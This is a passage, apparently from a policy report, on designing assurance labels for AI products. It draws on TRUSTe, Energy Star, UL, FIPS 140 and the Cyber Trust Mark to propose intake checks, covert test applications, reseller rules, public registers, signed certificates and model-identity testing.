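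A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better than TRUSTe. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (1.0%) were untrustworthy, though the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Both schemes charged applicants, up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine, so fees alone can't explain TRUSTe's result. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But the stricter review was slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

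TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. This objection is fair, because a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, and Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors who saw the seal probably expected protection from spyware and spam too. TRUSTe also said that it had never certified one of the sites Edelman had named, and that the site was on its list of customers because of a database error.

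### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that sells software for passing security audits, of fabricating the evidence behind its customers' reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims, which concern SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, a security management standard. Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. The original post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also accuses the company of hosting web pages that listed security measures its customers had never put in place.

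According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical and shared a typing error. Delve's chief executive replied that the source was a hacker, not a whistleblower. That may be true, but how the source obtained the reports doesn't affect their accuracy. The startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and a class action followed.

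These are still allegations, and identical wording alone doesn't prove them. Auditors use templates, so two honest reports can share most of their text, including its mistakes. Identical findings about different companies would be much stronger evidence. The case matters for AI labels because each report seemed to come from an independent auditor. If the allegations are true, a certification body that checked only for an auditor's signature would have accepted every report. IANS also warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk themselves.

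### An intake procedure for AI labels

An AI scheme owner has one advantage over Energy Star, which covered more than 40,000 product models in 2009. It will probably receive far fewer applications, so its certification body can afford to have someone read each one. It could proceed in this order, with the cheapest checks first:

Before granting a label, the issuer should find the applicant in the official company register, telephone it on a number that does not come from the application, and ask who built the model. If another company did, the issuer should get that company's written consent. The issuer should obtain the test report directly from the evaluator, which must be on the scheme owner's list of recognised evaluators, and ask which company gave the evaluator access to the model. It should then compare the version, dates, conditions and results with the application. One person should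 read the whole application and the product page, and ask the evaluator to explain any unusual result. The applicant's assurances cannot fill a gap in the evidence. The issuer should also open an ordinary customer account under an unrelated name and run a sample of the label's own tests on the live product. A second person, who has had no contact with the applicant, should make the decision and give written reasons, and a refused applicant may appeal. The issuer should release the seal files only after the applicant has been accepted and has signed the licence, and should add the label to the public register on the same day. It should also record the date of the next review, and the label lapses automatically if nobody has completed the review by then.

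The last rule would have made the most difference in the TRUSTe case. When TRUSTe missed a review, its customers kept their seals and so had no reason to complain. If the label lapses when a review is missed, the label holder will press the scheme owner to carry it out.

The test on the live product needs only a modest sample. The certification body could have Tern-2 summarise 200 new documents of the kind Ostrey Labs used, and investigate if 11 or more summaries contain an invented fact. If the true rate is the 2.8% that Ostrey Labs reported, the result will trigger an investigation only about 3% of the time. If the applicant has submitted a false report and the true rate is 10%, it will do so about 99% of the time. But a product with a true rate of 6%, just over the label's limit of 5%, would avoid investigation about one time in three, so the sample is good at exposing fraud but can't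 replace the full test. At ten minutes a summary, two readers would need about 67 hours in total, which is manageable for a developer but may be a lot for a small vendor.

A fraudulent vendor could also pass this check without its own model by sending every request to Tern-2 and presenting the answers as its own. The results would then match the genuine report. Energy Star had no equivalent problem because a refrigerator can't draw its cooling remotely from another manufacturer's product. To prevent this fraud, the certification body needs to ask the evaluator who gave it access to the model, and to get the original developer's consent if the applicant did not build it.

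The company should also commit in its application to giving every changed version a new number. ENERGY STAR recommends this for appliances and requires manufacturers to tell the certification body about changes that could affect performance. New version numbers matter even more for hosted models, because buyers can't see when those models change.

Edelman notes that a scheme earns money only when it certifies a site. Certification bodies can remove part of the incentive to approve applicants by charging the full fee upfront, whatever they decide. They will still want satisfied customers to return, so the scheme owner should publish how many applications each body refuses. A body that refuses far fewer than the others deserves a closer look, although a low refusal rate does not prove that it is lax, since honest applicants may have prepared well. Certification bodies should also share their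 refusals with each other, because otherwise a rejected applicant can simply apply to another body.

### Testing the scheme with false applications

The scheme owner can test these checks by copying GAO's method. It hires an outside team to invent several vendors, with websites, telephone numbers and working demonstrations, and to apply through the normal channels. Only a few people at the scheme owner know about the test, and reviewers at the certification bodies do not. The certification bodies' contracts should say that covert tests will happen, but not when.

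Each false application should contain one fault and be complete in every other respect. If a reviewer rejects an altered report because the form lacks a signature, the team learns nothing about whether anyone checks reports. A first round might include these:

| Application | What is wrong | What should expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Report from an invented evaluator with its own website | The evaluator does not exist | The list of recognised evaluators |
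| Genuine Tern-2 report with another product's name on it | Nobody tested the product | A copy from the evaluator |
| Genuine report with "version 2.1" changed to "version 2.2" | Nobody tested that version | A copy from the evaluator |
| Altered report showing 2.8% where the original shows 6.8% | The product failed | A copy from the evaluator, or the live sample |
| Genuine Tern-2 report from a vendor that claims to have built the model and forwards requests to it | The vendor has no model | The evaluator's record of who gave it access |
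| No report, but a confident email when the reviewer asks for one | There is no evidence | Refusal to accept the applicant's word |
| Product page stating that the software runs without electricity | The product is impossible | Somebody reading the page |
| Honest application from a small, unknown company | Nothing | Nothing, as it should pass |

The first application would answer the question that the decorative lights left open. The honest application is an addition to GAO's design, which used only fake products. Without an honest application, a certification body could get a perfect score by rejecting every company it had never heard of.

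The team should record whether each fake passed, which check caught it, how long the decision took, and whether the applicant received the seal files early. It needs more than a handful of attempts to draw firm conclusions. If a certification body rejects all 10 altered reports it receives, the true share that would get through could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it rejects 30 out of 30, the upper limit falls to about 10%. These limits assume that real fraudsters are no more skilled than the team.

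GAO's experience with purchase requests shows that a covert test can mislead real buyers. Someone who knows about the test should therefore stop any fake application that is approved before it reaches the public register. The test team must not sell anything, and it needs written permission from the scheme owner and from any evaluator whose report it alters. Without that permission, the team would be committing the forgery that the scheme is supposed to prevent.

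If a fake applicant passes, the scheme owner should re-examine the labels that the same reviewer granted to real applicants on the same kind of evidence. Once the certification body has fixed the fault, the owner should repeat the test with new vendors and publish the results either way. Publishing a failure will be embarrassing, but a year after headlines about Energy Star certifying a gas-powered alarm clock, manufacturers and retailers told GAO that the brand was still strong.

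False applications can't expose an evaluator that writes favourable reports for real customers without doing the work, as the auditors in the Delve case allegedly did. Such an evaluator would confirm every figure when the certification body asked. To catch it, the scheme owner has to pick some accepted reports each year, get the model's original outputs from the evaluator, and pay someone else to rescore them.

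## Setting rules for resellers and white-label products

Suppose Tern-2 has passed every check and its developer holds a genuine label. The cloud company that hosts the model as Larkspur Text and the vendor that builds Notewright and WardNote on it will both want to use that label. The scheme owner can choose from four rules. It can forbid any transfer of the label. It can let the label pass to an identical product once the new seller has registered it. It can allow only a component claim, which states that the product contains an assessed part. Or it can require the new seller to have its own product assessed.

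A ban on transfers is the easiest rule to run and a good default. Energy Star starts with this rule. In its reporting form for companies that sell light bulbs, *ENERGY STAR Lamps Partner Unit Shipment Data for Calendar Year 2020*, EPA reminds them that they need certification under their own partnership for every product that carries a brand they own or license. A factory's certification therefore doesn't cover the same bulb sold under a supermarket's brand. But an AI scheme that had only this rule would waste money, because the cloud company would have to pay for a full test of a model that Ostrey Labs had just tested.

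### Identical products under another name

The American safety-testing company UL Solutions lets companies sell identical certified products under different brand names, all with the UL mark, through its *Multiple Listing Service for UL Certified Products*. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2020) require an authorisation form signed by both the company that had the original product tested and the company that wants to put its name on it. They allow the renamed product to differ from the original only in colour, trim, names, model designation, literature and other features that UL considers superficial.

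UL then issues a "correlation sheet", which authorises the original manufacturer to apply the mark to the renamed version. The private-label company doesn't apply the mark itself, so the mark goes on at a factory that UL already monitors. If UL withdraws certification from the original product for any reason, every renamed version loses it at the same time. Either company can end the arrangement by written notice. UL (2025) adds, in guidance for customers in Taiwan, that the private-label company can submit its application only after the original product has passed, and that the sheet pairs the two companies' names and model numbers.

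ICC-ES, which evaluates building products against building codes, ties each private-label listing to a "master" report. The listing must match that report unless the report's holder has narrowed the listing, and both must have the same renewal date. An AI scheme should also require matching renewal dates. Otherwise a vendor could register a renamed copy of Tern-2 in January 2027 and keep the seal long after the original label had expired in February.

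The US government's FIPS 140 standard covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate these modules, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) includes a procedure for rebranding them. An accredited laboratory must determine that the renamed module is identical to the original except for code changes needed for the new branding, such as a different name, version number, logo or colour scheme. The company rebranding the module may not fix unrelated bugs at the same time.

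The laboratory also submits the original maker's written approval, which must state who controls the code, who is responsible for updating it, and whether the new seller may let another company rebrand the product again. Further rebranding is not allowed without explicit permission. AI products often pass through several companies, so an AI scheme should ask the original developer whether it permits further rebranding.

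Under FIPS rebranding, the new seller gets a certificate in its own name, and the procedure has no clause that ends this certificate when the original lapses. UL's service avoids this weakness. The software company wolfSSL markets FIPS rebranding as proof that a module is "not just a third-party component", although the module is still made by a third party. SafeLogic's *Why FIPS Rebranding Is Not Enough* warns that keeping such a certificate up to date is far harder than getting it. SafeLogic sells a competing service, but the warning is plausible, and it would apply even more to hosted models. A renamed copy should therefore lose its label whenever the original does.

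It is harder to establish that two hosted models are identical than to do the same for two physical products, such as toasters. The certification body could compare a hash of the reseller's model file (a short code that changes if anything in the file does) with the developer's, and then compare the settings, standing instructions and filters. It should also test the live service with the 200-document sample suggested for new applicants. The sample alone isn't enough, because two different models can both have low rates of invented facts. Rebranding a model probably means adding a line to the standing instructions that tells it its new name. If everything else matches, the sample should be a sufficient check on that change.

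### Products that contain an assessed part

A validated cryptographic module is usually a small part of the product that contains it. NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* therefore prescribes two wordings. The seller writes "FIPS 140-3 validated" if the module is itself the product and "FIPS 140-3 Inside" if it is only a part, followed in both cases by the certificate number. The number is the most useful part because a buyer can use it to look up which module the certificate covers.

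Buyers still confuse a validated product with one that only contains a validated module. *Deconstructing FIPS 140-3*, by the consultancy Corsec, puts this mistake first in its list of myths. NIST makes the confusion more likely by allowing the same logo with both "Validated" and "Inside". It also allows both phrases for "historical" validations, which it has moved off the active list. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says every certificate under the older FIPS 140-2 standard was due to move to the historical list on 21 September 2026, and calls this a hard procurement deadline. A seller can still truthfully advertise "FIPS 140-2 Inside" after that date. For AI labels, a seller's claim that a product contains a labelled component should end when the component's label ends.

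UL has a separate mark for parts, the Recognized Component Mark, which UL says is not evidence of the listing that installation codes may require. Having a separate mark only helps buyers who know that there are two.

The US organic label goes further and withholds the seal. The Department of Agriculture's regulations sort processed foods by their share of organic ingredients, by weight or volume and leaving out water and salt:

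| Organic share | Wording on the front of the package | USDA seal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | "100 percent organic" | Allowed |
| At least 95% | "Organic" | Allowed |
| At least 70% | "Made with organic" and up to three ingredients or food groups | Not allowed |
| Under 70% | No organic claim; the ingredient list may identify organic ingredients | Not allowed |

A soup made with 80% organic ingredients can say so on its label but can't carry the organic seal, so shoppers who look only for the seal won't mistake it for an organic soup. This is a better model for AI than the shared FIPS logo. The percentages don't carry over, though, because a small change to the software around a model may invalidate its test results, whereas organic carrots stay organic whatever else is in the soup. A vendor could write only 1% of a product's code and still double the number of made-up facts in its output.

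China requires a kind of component claim. Public-facing AI services that could influence public opinion must go through a government registration procedure, and developers may then build applications on the registered models. In an April 2024 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China required applications already on the market to name the registered model they use and give its registration number, in a prominent place or on the product details page. The number identifies the model but doesn't show whether the application's developer has modified it, so an AI assurance scheme would need to add that information.

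For an AI label, then, a component claim should appear in plain text without the seal. Take a second invented vendor, whose product Briefdesk cuts long documents into parts and sends each part to Tern-2 unaltered. It could write:

> Briefdesk runs on Tern-2 version 2.1. Tern-2 holds label 0417 for invented facts in English news and business summaries, valid until 28 February 2027. Nobody has independently assessed Briefdesk.

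The scheme owner can't forbid vendors from truthfully saying that a product contains a certified component, so its rule on component claims mainly controls use of the seal. A standard wording is still worth publishing, because most honest vendors will copy it rather than write their own.

### A procedure for choosing the rule

The certification body could ask these questions in order, stopping at the first one that settles the matter:

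1. Is the original label valid today, and does it cover a product? If it has expired, or covers only a company's management system, it can't extend to anyone else's product.
2. Has the seller changed only the name, branding and literature? If so, it may register the product as identical, with the original developer's written consent, and use the seal.
3. Has the seller made only changes that call for a retest, such as edits to the standing instructions? If so, it may register the product once that product has passed the label's full tests.
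4. Has the seller made larger changes around the model but left the model itself unaltered? If so, it may make a component claim without the seal.
5. Has the seller altered the model? If so, it may state in plain text which model it started from, but nothing more.

A seller who stops at question 4 or 5 and wants its own label needs a fresh assessment. FIPS 140 has an intermediate route for updated modules, which can avoid a full new submission if the changes affect less than 30% of their security functions and less than 30% of each of several other categories, such as self-tests. That works because a laboratory can count security functions, but nobody can usefully count the share of a language model's behaviour that fine-tuning has changed. The experiments on fine-tuning also found that even harmless data can have large effects.

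Larkspur Text moves on to question 2 if the cloud company hosts version 2.1 uncompressed, with the developer's default instructions and filter. Ostrey Labs tested the model on the developer's own service, so the certification body still has to check that the hosted copy matches the one tested. If it does, the cloud company can show the seal beside "Larkspur Text, running Tern-2 version 2.1" until 28 February 2027.

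Notewright reaches question 5 because the vendor fine-tuned Tern-2 on medical notes. The vendor may write "We started from Tern-2 version 2.1 and trained it further on medical notes. Nobody has independently tested Notewright." "Contains Tern-2" is also true in ordinary English, but "started from" is better because the model that Ostrey Labs tested is no longer the one writing the summaries. To get a seal, the vendor needs an evaluator to test Notewright on medical notes. The scheme owner would also have to decide whether 5% is still an acceptable limit when the invented fact could be a drug dose.

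If WardNote differs from Notewright only in name, the vendor can register it as identical to Notewright once Notewright has its own label. If the vendor gives WardNote different instructions for the health market, WardNote has to pass the label's tests itself. The assessment of Briefdesk stops at question 4, because splitting documents is one of the changes that should end a label.

Probably few white-label products will qualify as identical, because most vendors add some instructions of their own. Vendors will complain that the procedure makes them pay to test a model somebody has already tested. That complaint is fair from the cloud company, which is why it only needs a sample, but weak from the maker of Notewright, whose model nobody has tested.

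### Energy Star's private-label bulbs

In the American LED bulb market, one factory often supplies many brands. ENERGY STAR's *LED Lamps Original Equipment Manufacturer Performance Assessment* (2022) describes the most common arrangement, in which a manufacturer sells the same model to several companies and each puts its own name on it. If a bulb fails a test after going on sale, the EPA notifies the tested brand and every other brand selling the same model, and all of them can dispute the result. The manufacturer may not get this notice if it doesn't sell the bulb under its own name, even though it is the company that can fix the fault. An AI assurance scheme should notify the original developer as well.

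ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing Roles and Responsibilities* makes the brand owner responsible for verification tests, even if the manufacturer arranged the original certification. A product sold under several brand names counts only once towards the number of tests a certification body must carry out.

Between 2015 and 2020 the programme tested 1,498 LED bulbs and disqualified 14% of them. The EPA found that disqualification rates ranged from 0% to 67% among the 53 manufacturers that had at least five products tested.

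Both extremes come from small samples. The manufacturer at 67% failed six tests out of nine. Fourteen manufacturers had no failures, but four of them had only five products tested, and a manufacturer with an average failure rate would pass five tests in a row nearly half the time. The larger samples are more convincing. One manufacturer failed 37 tests out of 100 and another failed 1 out of 60, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The manufacturer with 37 failures accounted for about 7% of all the tests but more than a sixth of the disqualifications.

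Differences this large show that it matters who made a bulb, even though the products tested are not quite a fair sample of each factory's output. The EPA and others nominate up to half of them, and earlier failures make a nomination more likely. The brand on the box may not show who made the bulb, and the EPA's report identifies manufacturers only by letter codes, apart from a few that won awards. The EPA sends each manufacturer a letter with its results and encourages brand owners to ask for it, but a manufacturer with a bad record has little reason to share it.

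In 2013 the EPA's ENERGY STAR program introduced "heightened oversight" for compact fluorescent bulbs. Manufacturers with above-average failure rates faced more tests, and brands that bought from them had to give extra assurances about every model those manufacturers supplied. ENERGY STAR reports that the disqualification rate fell by a third from 2013 to 2016 "as a result" of these efforts.

The fall may be real, but the evidence doesn't show what caused it. The EPA had no control group of manufacturers without extra oversight, and the report doesn't give the rates or the number of bulbs behind the claim. The technology was already mature, and a new bulb specification arrived during the programme. Four of the five worst manufacturers never certified a compact fluorescent bulb under that specification. If weak suppliers leave, the average improves even if no remaining factory makes a better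 bulb.

The LED figures give a rough idea of how much departures alone can lower the failure rate. Without the five manufacturers with the highest failure rates, the overall LED rate would have been 12.7% instead of 14.1%, a fall of only a tenth. Also excluding the manufacturer that failed 37 tests would have brought it to 10.8%, a fall of nearly a quarter. So departures could explain much of a one-third drop if the worst compact fluorescent suppliers were large, but little of it if they were small. In the EPA's favour, it tested weak manufacturers more often, which should have pushed the measured rate up.

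The plan was also to drive out bad suppliers, and shoppers benefit whether those suppliers improve or leave. The difference matters more to someone copying the method. If oversight makes suppliers improve, the operators of an AI scheme can expect better models from the same developers. If it only makes them leave, those developers may continue to sell without the label. The LED disqualification rate also fell, from 18% in 2017, when the EPA began comparing LED manufacturers, to 11% in 2020. That fits the EPA's explanation, but there is no control group here either, and LEDs may have been improving anyway.

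The notification system doesn't depend on this claim, and it is the part most worth copying. If a retest finds that Tern-2 invents facts in 9% of summaries, the owner of an AI scheme can warn every registered seller the same day, provided it has kept a list of them. The scheme owner should also record failures against both the developer and the vendor, because a vendor can spoil a good model by fine-tuning it, whereas a faulty bulb usually leaves the factory faulty. It should publish the names once there are enough tests to be fair.

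### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

A company that puts its own name on someone else's AI system can also acquire legal duties. The EU AI Act places most of its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, on the "provider". Normally this is the company that developed the system and put it on the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways in which another company becomes the provider:

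- it puts its name or trade mark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Mishcon de Reya's *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system* (2026) gives the example of a financial firm that buys a credit-scoring tool and adds its own logo. The firm then has to maintain the technical documentation, run a quality management system, complete a conformity assessment and report incidents, even if the original developer did all the rebranding work. It risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

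The clause on names applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The clauses on modification and changed purpose have no such exception. Mishcon de Reya advises that a company that rebrands a system stays liable under the Act whatever its contract says, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the clause on names. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for the Act, may settle the point in its guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which it was still preparing in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Until then, a company that relies on the contract exception is taking a risk.

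When a new company becomes the provider, the original one stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, for example for testing. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets. It has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A developer of general-purpose AI can do that with one sentence in its terms of use, and many probably will. The exception makes less sense for a system that was high-risk from the start, since nobody needs to change it into one.

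A company that supplies only a part of a high-risk system, such as a model, must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help it will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

WardNote may not be high-risk if it only summarises notes for a doctor, but it would be if it counts as a medical device requiring outside assessment. If the clinic bought Notewright as a summariser and then began using it to rank emergency patients by urgency, one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, the clinic itself could become the provider. It would then need documents from the vendor, unless the vendor had ruled out such uses.

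None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which the National Law Review identifies as (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them all when it came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products already covered by EU safety law.

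Article 25 determines who is responsible to the regulator, but it doesn't cover who may use a private assurance label. A vendor can become the provider of a high-risk system and still have no right to use the seal awarded to the model inside it. The list of what the original provider must hand over is also useful to scheme owners. It includes "known limitations and failure modes", which the certification body needs from the developer of Tern-2 before it assesses Notewright.

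### Should vendors have to name the model?

Without the name of the underlying model, the clinic can't check a component claim or find out whether a reported fault affects WardNote. The vendor's own assurances can't fully replace this information. In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) advise companies not to treat a supplier's marketing material as evidence for their own claims, and to write contracts that require testing reports and notice of material changes. A vendor that follows this advice already has most of what a scheme owner would ask for.

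Vendors have commercial reasons to object to disclosure. If the clinic learns that WardNote is mostly Tern-2, it may rent Tern-2 directly to avoid paying the vendor's margin. Competitors would also learn which model works well for medical notes. The vendor's contract with its supplier may forbid disclosure too. wolfSSL's sales pitch suggests that some companies will pay to make a component they bought look like their own.

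In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) makes a related argument about Article 25. If suppliers think the duty to share information is uncertain or excessive, they may refuse to supply high-risk uses, which would be especially harmful in fields such as medicine. The paper comes from a think tank project with support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light duties, though Schnurr alone is responsible for its views. The argument is strongest against demands for training data or design documents, which reveal far more than a model's name and version.

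Schnurr also points out practical difficulties. A vendor that rents a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent may combine several models and call outside services while it runs, and the operators of those services may not know they have become part of a high-risk system. The vendor of such a product might be unable to give one name, and a full list could change every week.

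The scheme owner can meet most of these objections by varying who gets the information. It should know the underlying model of every product it registers or assesses, as UL does through its correlation sheets, and it can keep the model's identity confidential if the seller makes no public claim about the model. A seller that mentions the underlying model's label must publicly name the model and version. That seller has a weak case for secrecy because it is using the model's reputation to sell its own product. A clinic or other buyer with a high-stakes use can ask for the name in confidence before signing the contract.

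A scheme owner has no power over a vendor that makes no label claim, and only a law like China's could require that vendor to tell everyone which model it uses. There is a reasonable case for such a law in medicine, where a fault in one model could affect hundreds of products, but a weaker one for a tool that writes birthday invitations. Vendors that switch between models to save money could comply by listing every model they might use, but they should mention a label only if every listed model has it.

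## Letting buyers check that a label applies

A clinic that scans the seal on the WardNote page may reach a genuine entry in the scheme owner's public register. The entry shows that label 0417 is valid, but the label belongs to Tern-2 version 2.1, and the vendor has fine-tuned that model. The clinic has to check that the label is valid and that the product on sale is the one the evaluator assessed. Looking up the label takes a minute. Identifying the product is easy with the model file, but a customer who sees only a hosted model's answers will find it hard.

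### The public register

The entry for the invented label could read:

> Label 0417. Status: valid since 1 September 2026. Expires: 28 February 2027. Product: Tern-2 version 2.1. Other registered names: Larkspur Text. Tested by: Ostrey Labs. Scope statement: [link]. This label does not cover any other product, including products built on Tern-2.

The clinic can answer its question most directly from the list of registered names, because WardNote isn't on it. A search for "WardNote" should also return a sentence such as "No label covers a product of this name", since a blank page looks like a fault in the website. Entries should stay in the register after a label ends. If the scheme owner deletes them, a buyer who finds nothing can't tell a withdrawn label from a forged one or a typing error.

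The seal should link directly to its entry in the register, but a forger can add a link to a copy of the register. QR codes make this easier because people can't read the address before they scan the code. The scheme owner should use one short web address for all entries and advise buyers to type it in themselves, followed by the label number. The owner also has to keep the register accurate and avoid database errors like TRUSTe's.

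### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary US label for the security of connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. In its 2024 order, the FCC, the US communications regulator, describes it as a government certification mark that appears with a QR code that links to a register. This is a good design for AI labels to copy because the mark fits on a box and the register can change after the box is printed.

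eCFR's *Internet Transparency for Consumers* says the register must list the names of the product and manufacturer, the date and current status of the authorisation, the administrator that granted it, the laboratory that ran the tests, and the date until which the manufacturer promises security updates. The register must also tell buyers how to change the default password.

Two parts of the design would work badly for AI. The register is decentralised, and manufacturers publish their own products' information, including the label's status. A company that has just lost its label has little reason to update that field quickly, so an AI scheme owner should control it. The required fields also omit the software version, although the FCC can add fields. Under the rules, the label covers units "identical" to the tested sample, allowing for variation from mass production, which is sensible for cameras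 from one factory but not for hosted models.

Nobody yet knows how well the design works, because the programme is still being set up. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, by the law firm Wiley, traces the programme's history up to 30 October 2026. The government announced the label in July 2023, and the rules took effect in August 2024. UL Solutions, the first lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025, partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about its ties to China. The ioXt Alliance replaced it in April 2026. An FCC notice records that another administrator, CTIA Certification, had left in August 2025.

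In August 2026 the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators, but conditional approval doesn't allow them to authorise the label (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). They first need accreditation for the programme, which they can't apply for until the FCC has set up the accreditation scheme. The security requirements, tests and details of the register are also unsettled. The commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027.

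The FCC published a notice on 23 November asking for comments on the remaining questions by 23 December. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a stakeholder committee recommended renewing labels every five years, while FCC staff prefer three because threats change quickly. Officials are also considering whether all QR codes should lead to a government-hosted address, which would help protect against copied registers. The notice also covers what to do when an administrator withdraws or loses its authority (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). An AI scheme that relies on private certification bodies should decide how to handle such departures before it grants any labels. If the scheme owner hosts the register, entries will remain available even if the company that issued them closes.

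### Signed certificates and withdrawal

Vendors often send certificates as files attached to a tender, where a forger can change the text and the link together. A digital signature lets the clinic detect the change. It works like this:

1. The scheme owner creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website.
2. It writes the certificate as a data file containing the label number, the product and version, the end date and the address of a status list.
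3. Its software computes a hash of the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which travels with the file.
4. The clinic's software computes the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has changed "Tern-2" to "WardNote", the check fails.
5. The clinic's software checks the end date, downloads the current status list and looks up the label number.

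The last step is necessary because the scheme owner can't take back a signature. If it withdraws the label in December, the copy on the clinic's computer still passes step 4. The scheme owner signs and dates a new status list every day, and marks label 0417 as withdrawn on the next one. The clinic's software should reject a list that is more than a day old, or a vendor could send one from before the withdrawal. If the software can't get a fresh list, it should show "status unknown". Web browsers have often accepted a website's certificate when the status check failed, so an attacker could defeat the check by blocking it.

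The scheme owner could instead issue certificates that last only a week and withdraw a label by not renewing its certificate. This needs no status list, but the certificate can remain usable for up to seven days after the owner decides to withdraw the label. The daily list is better for a label about medical summaries.

A signature also doesn't stop a vendor from attaching the unaltered certificate for Tern-2 to its offer for WardNote. The file will pass every step of the check, so the checking software should display "Valid for Tern-2 version 2.1" instead of a green tick. Anyone who steals the private key can sign new certificates, so the scheme owner should keep the key in dedicated hardware, and buyers should distrust any certificate whose number is missing from the register.

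### Checking a model file

Someone who holds a copy of the model can identify it with the same tools. A large model usually comes as many files. The developer computes a hash of each one, lists the hashes in a file called a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature shows that the list came from the developer. The cloud company that hosts Tern-2 recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If a single number in the model has changed, one of the hashes will differ.

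Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its file hashes, which is useful because either change can invalidate the label. Saving the same weights in a different file format also changes the hashes, so anyone who finds a mismatch should ask for an explanation before accusing the host of cheating. The manifest should also cover the default instructions and the filter settings.

A matching hash identifies the file on the disk, but it can't show that the cloud company is using that file to serve customers. The company could store Tern-2 for inspections and run a cheaper model for customers.

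### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can close this gap by reporting what they are running. They have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When the cloud company loads Tern-2 into it, the processor computes a hash of the software and the model. The clinic's software sends a random number, and the processor returns both the number and the hash, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The random number prevents the cloud company from replaying an old answer. The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the one in the public register, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

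The developer of a closed model can use this method without showing anyone the model, because only the hash is public. The method also covers every request, since the clinic's software can repeat the check on each new connection.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without the protection to measure how much it slows the model. With 64 requests at once, output fell about 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens (word fragments) per second. With a single request, output fell about 15%, and users waited 71 milliseconds for the first token instead of 65. A commercial host handles many requests at once, so the smaller figure is more relevant to its bills. But the model was small, and the experiment didn't test a large one spread over several processors.

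Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. The host must have suitable hardware and agree to offer the checks, and somebody has to publish the correct hashes for both the model and the software around it. The clinic must also trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that a host with physical access to the machine can't break into the chip. Attestation won't reveal whether the vendor edits the answers after they leave the protected area.

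### Testing a model through its interface

Without attestation, an outsider can only send requests and study the answers. Asking the model for its name is unreliable. When Cai and colleagues used standing instructions to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Llama, made by Meta, this usually hid the models' identity. Comparing answers word for word also fails, because different hosts of the same model never gave exactly the same answers across 100 requests, even with randomness in text generation switched off. Small differences in hardware and software probably explain this.

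*Model Equality Testing*, published by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in 2024, compares the distributions of the answers instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the genuine model and to the vendor's service, and computes

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the genuine model, y and y′ are answers from the vendor, and k measures how alike two answers are, for example by counting the positions where both have the same token. E is the average. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To decide how large a result is suspicious, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original, the test reports a difference.

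In the 2024 experiments, this test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against various alterations to a model, using about ten answers per prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. Compression or a software fault can cause such a difference, so it isn't proof of fraud.

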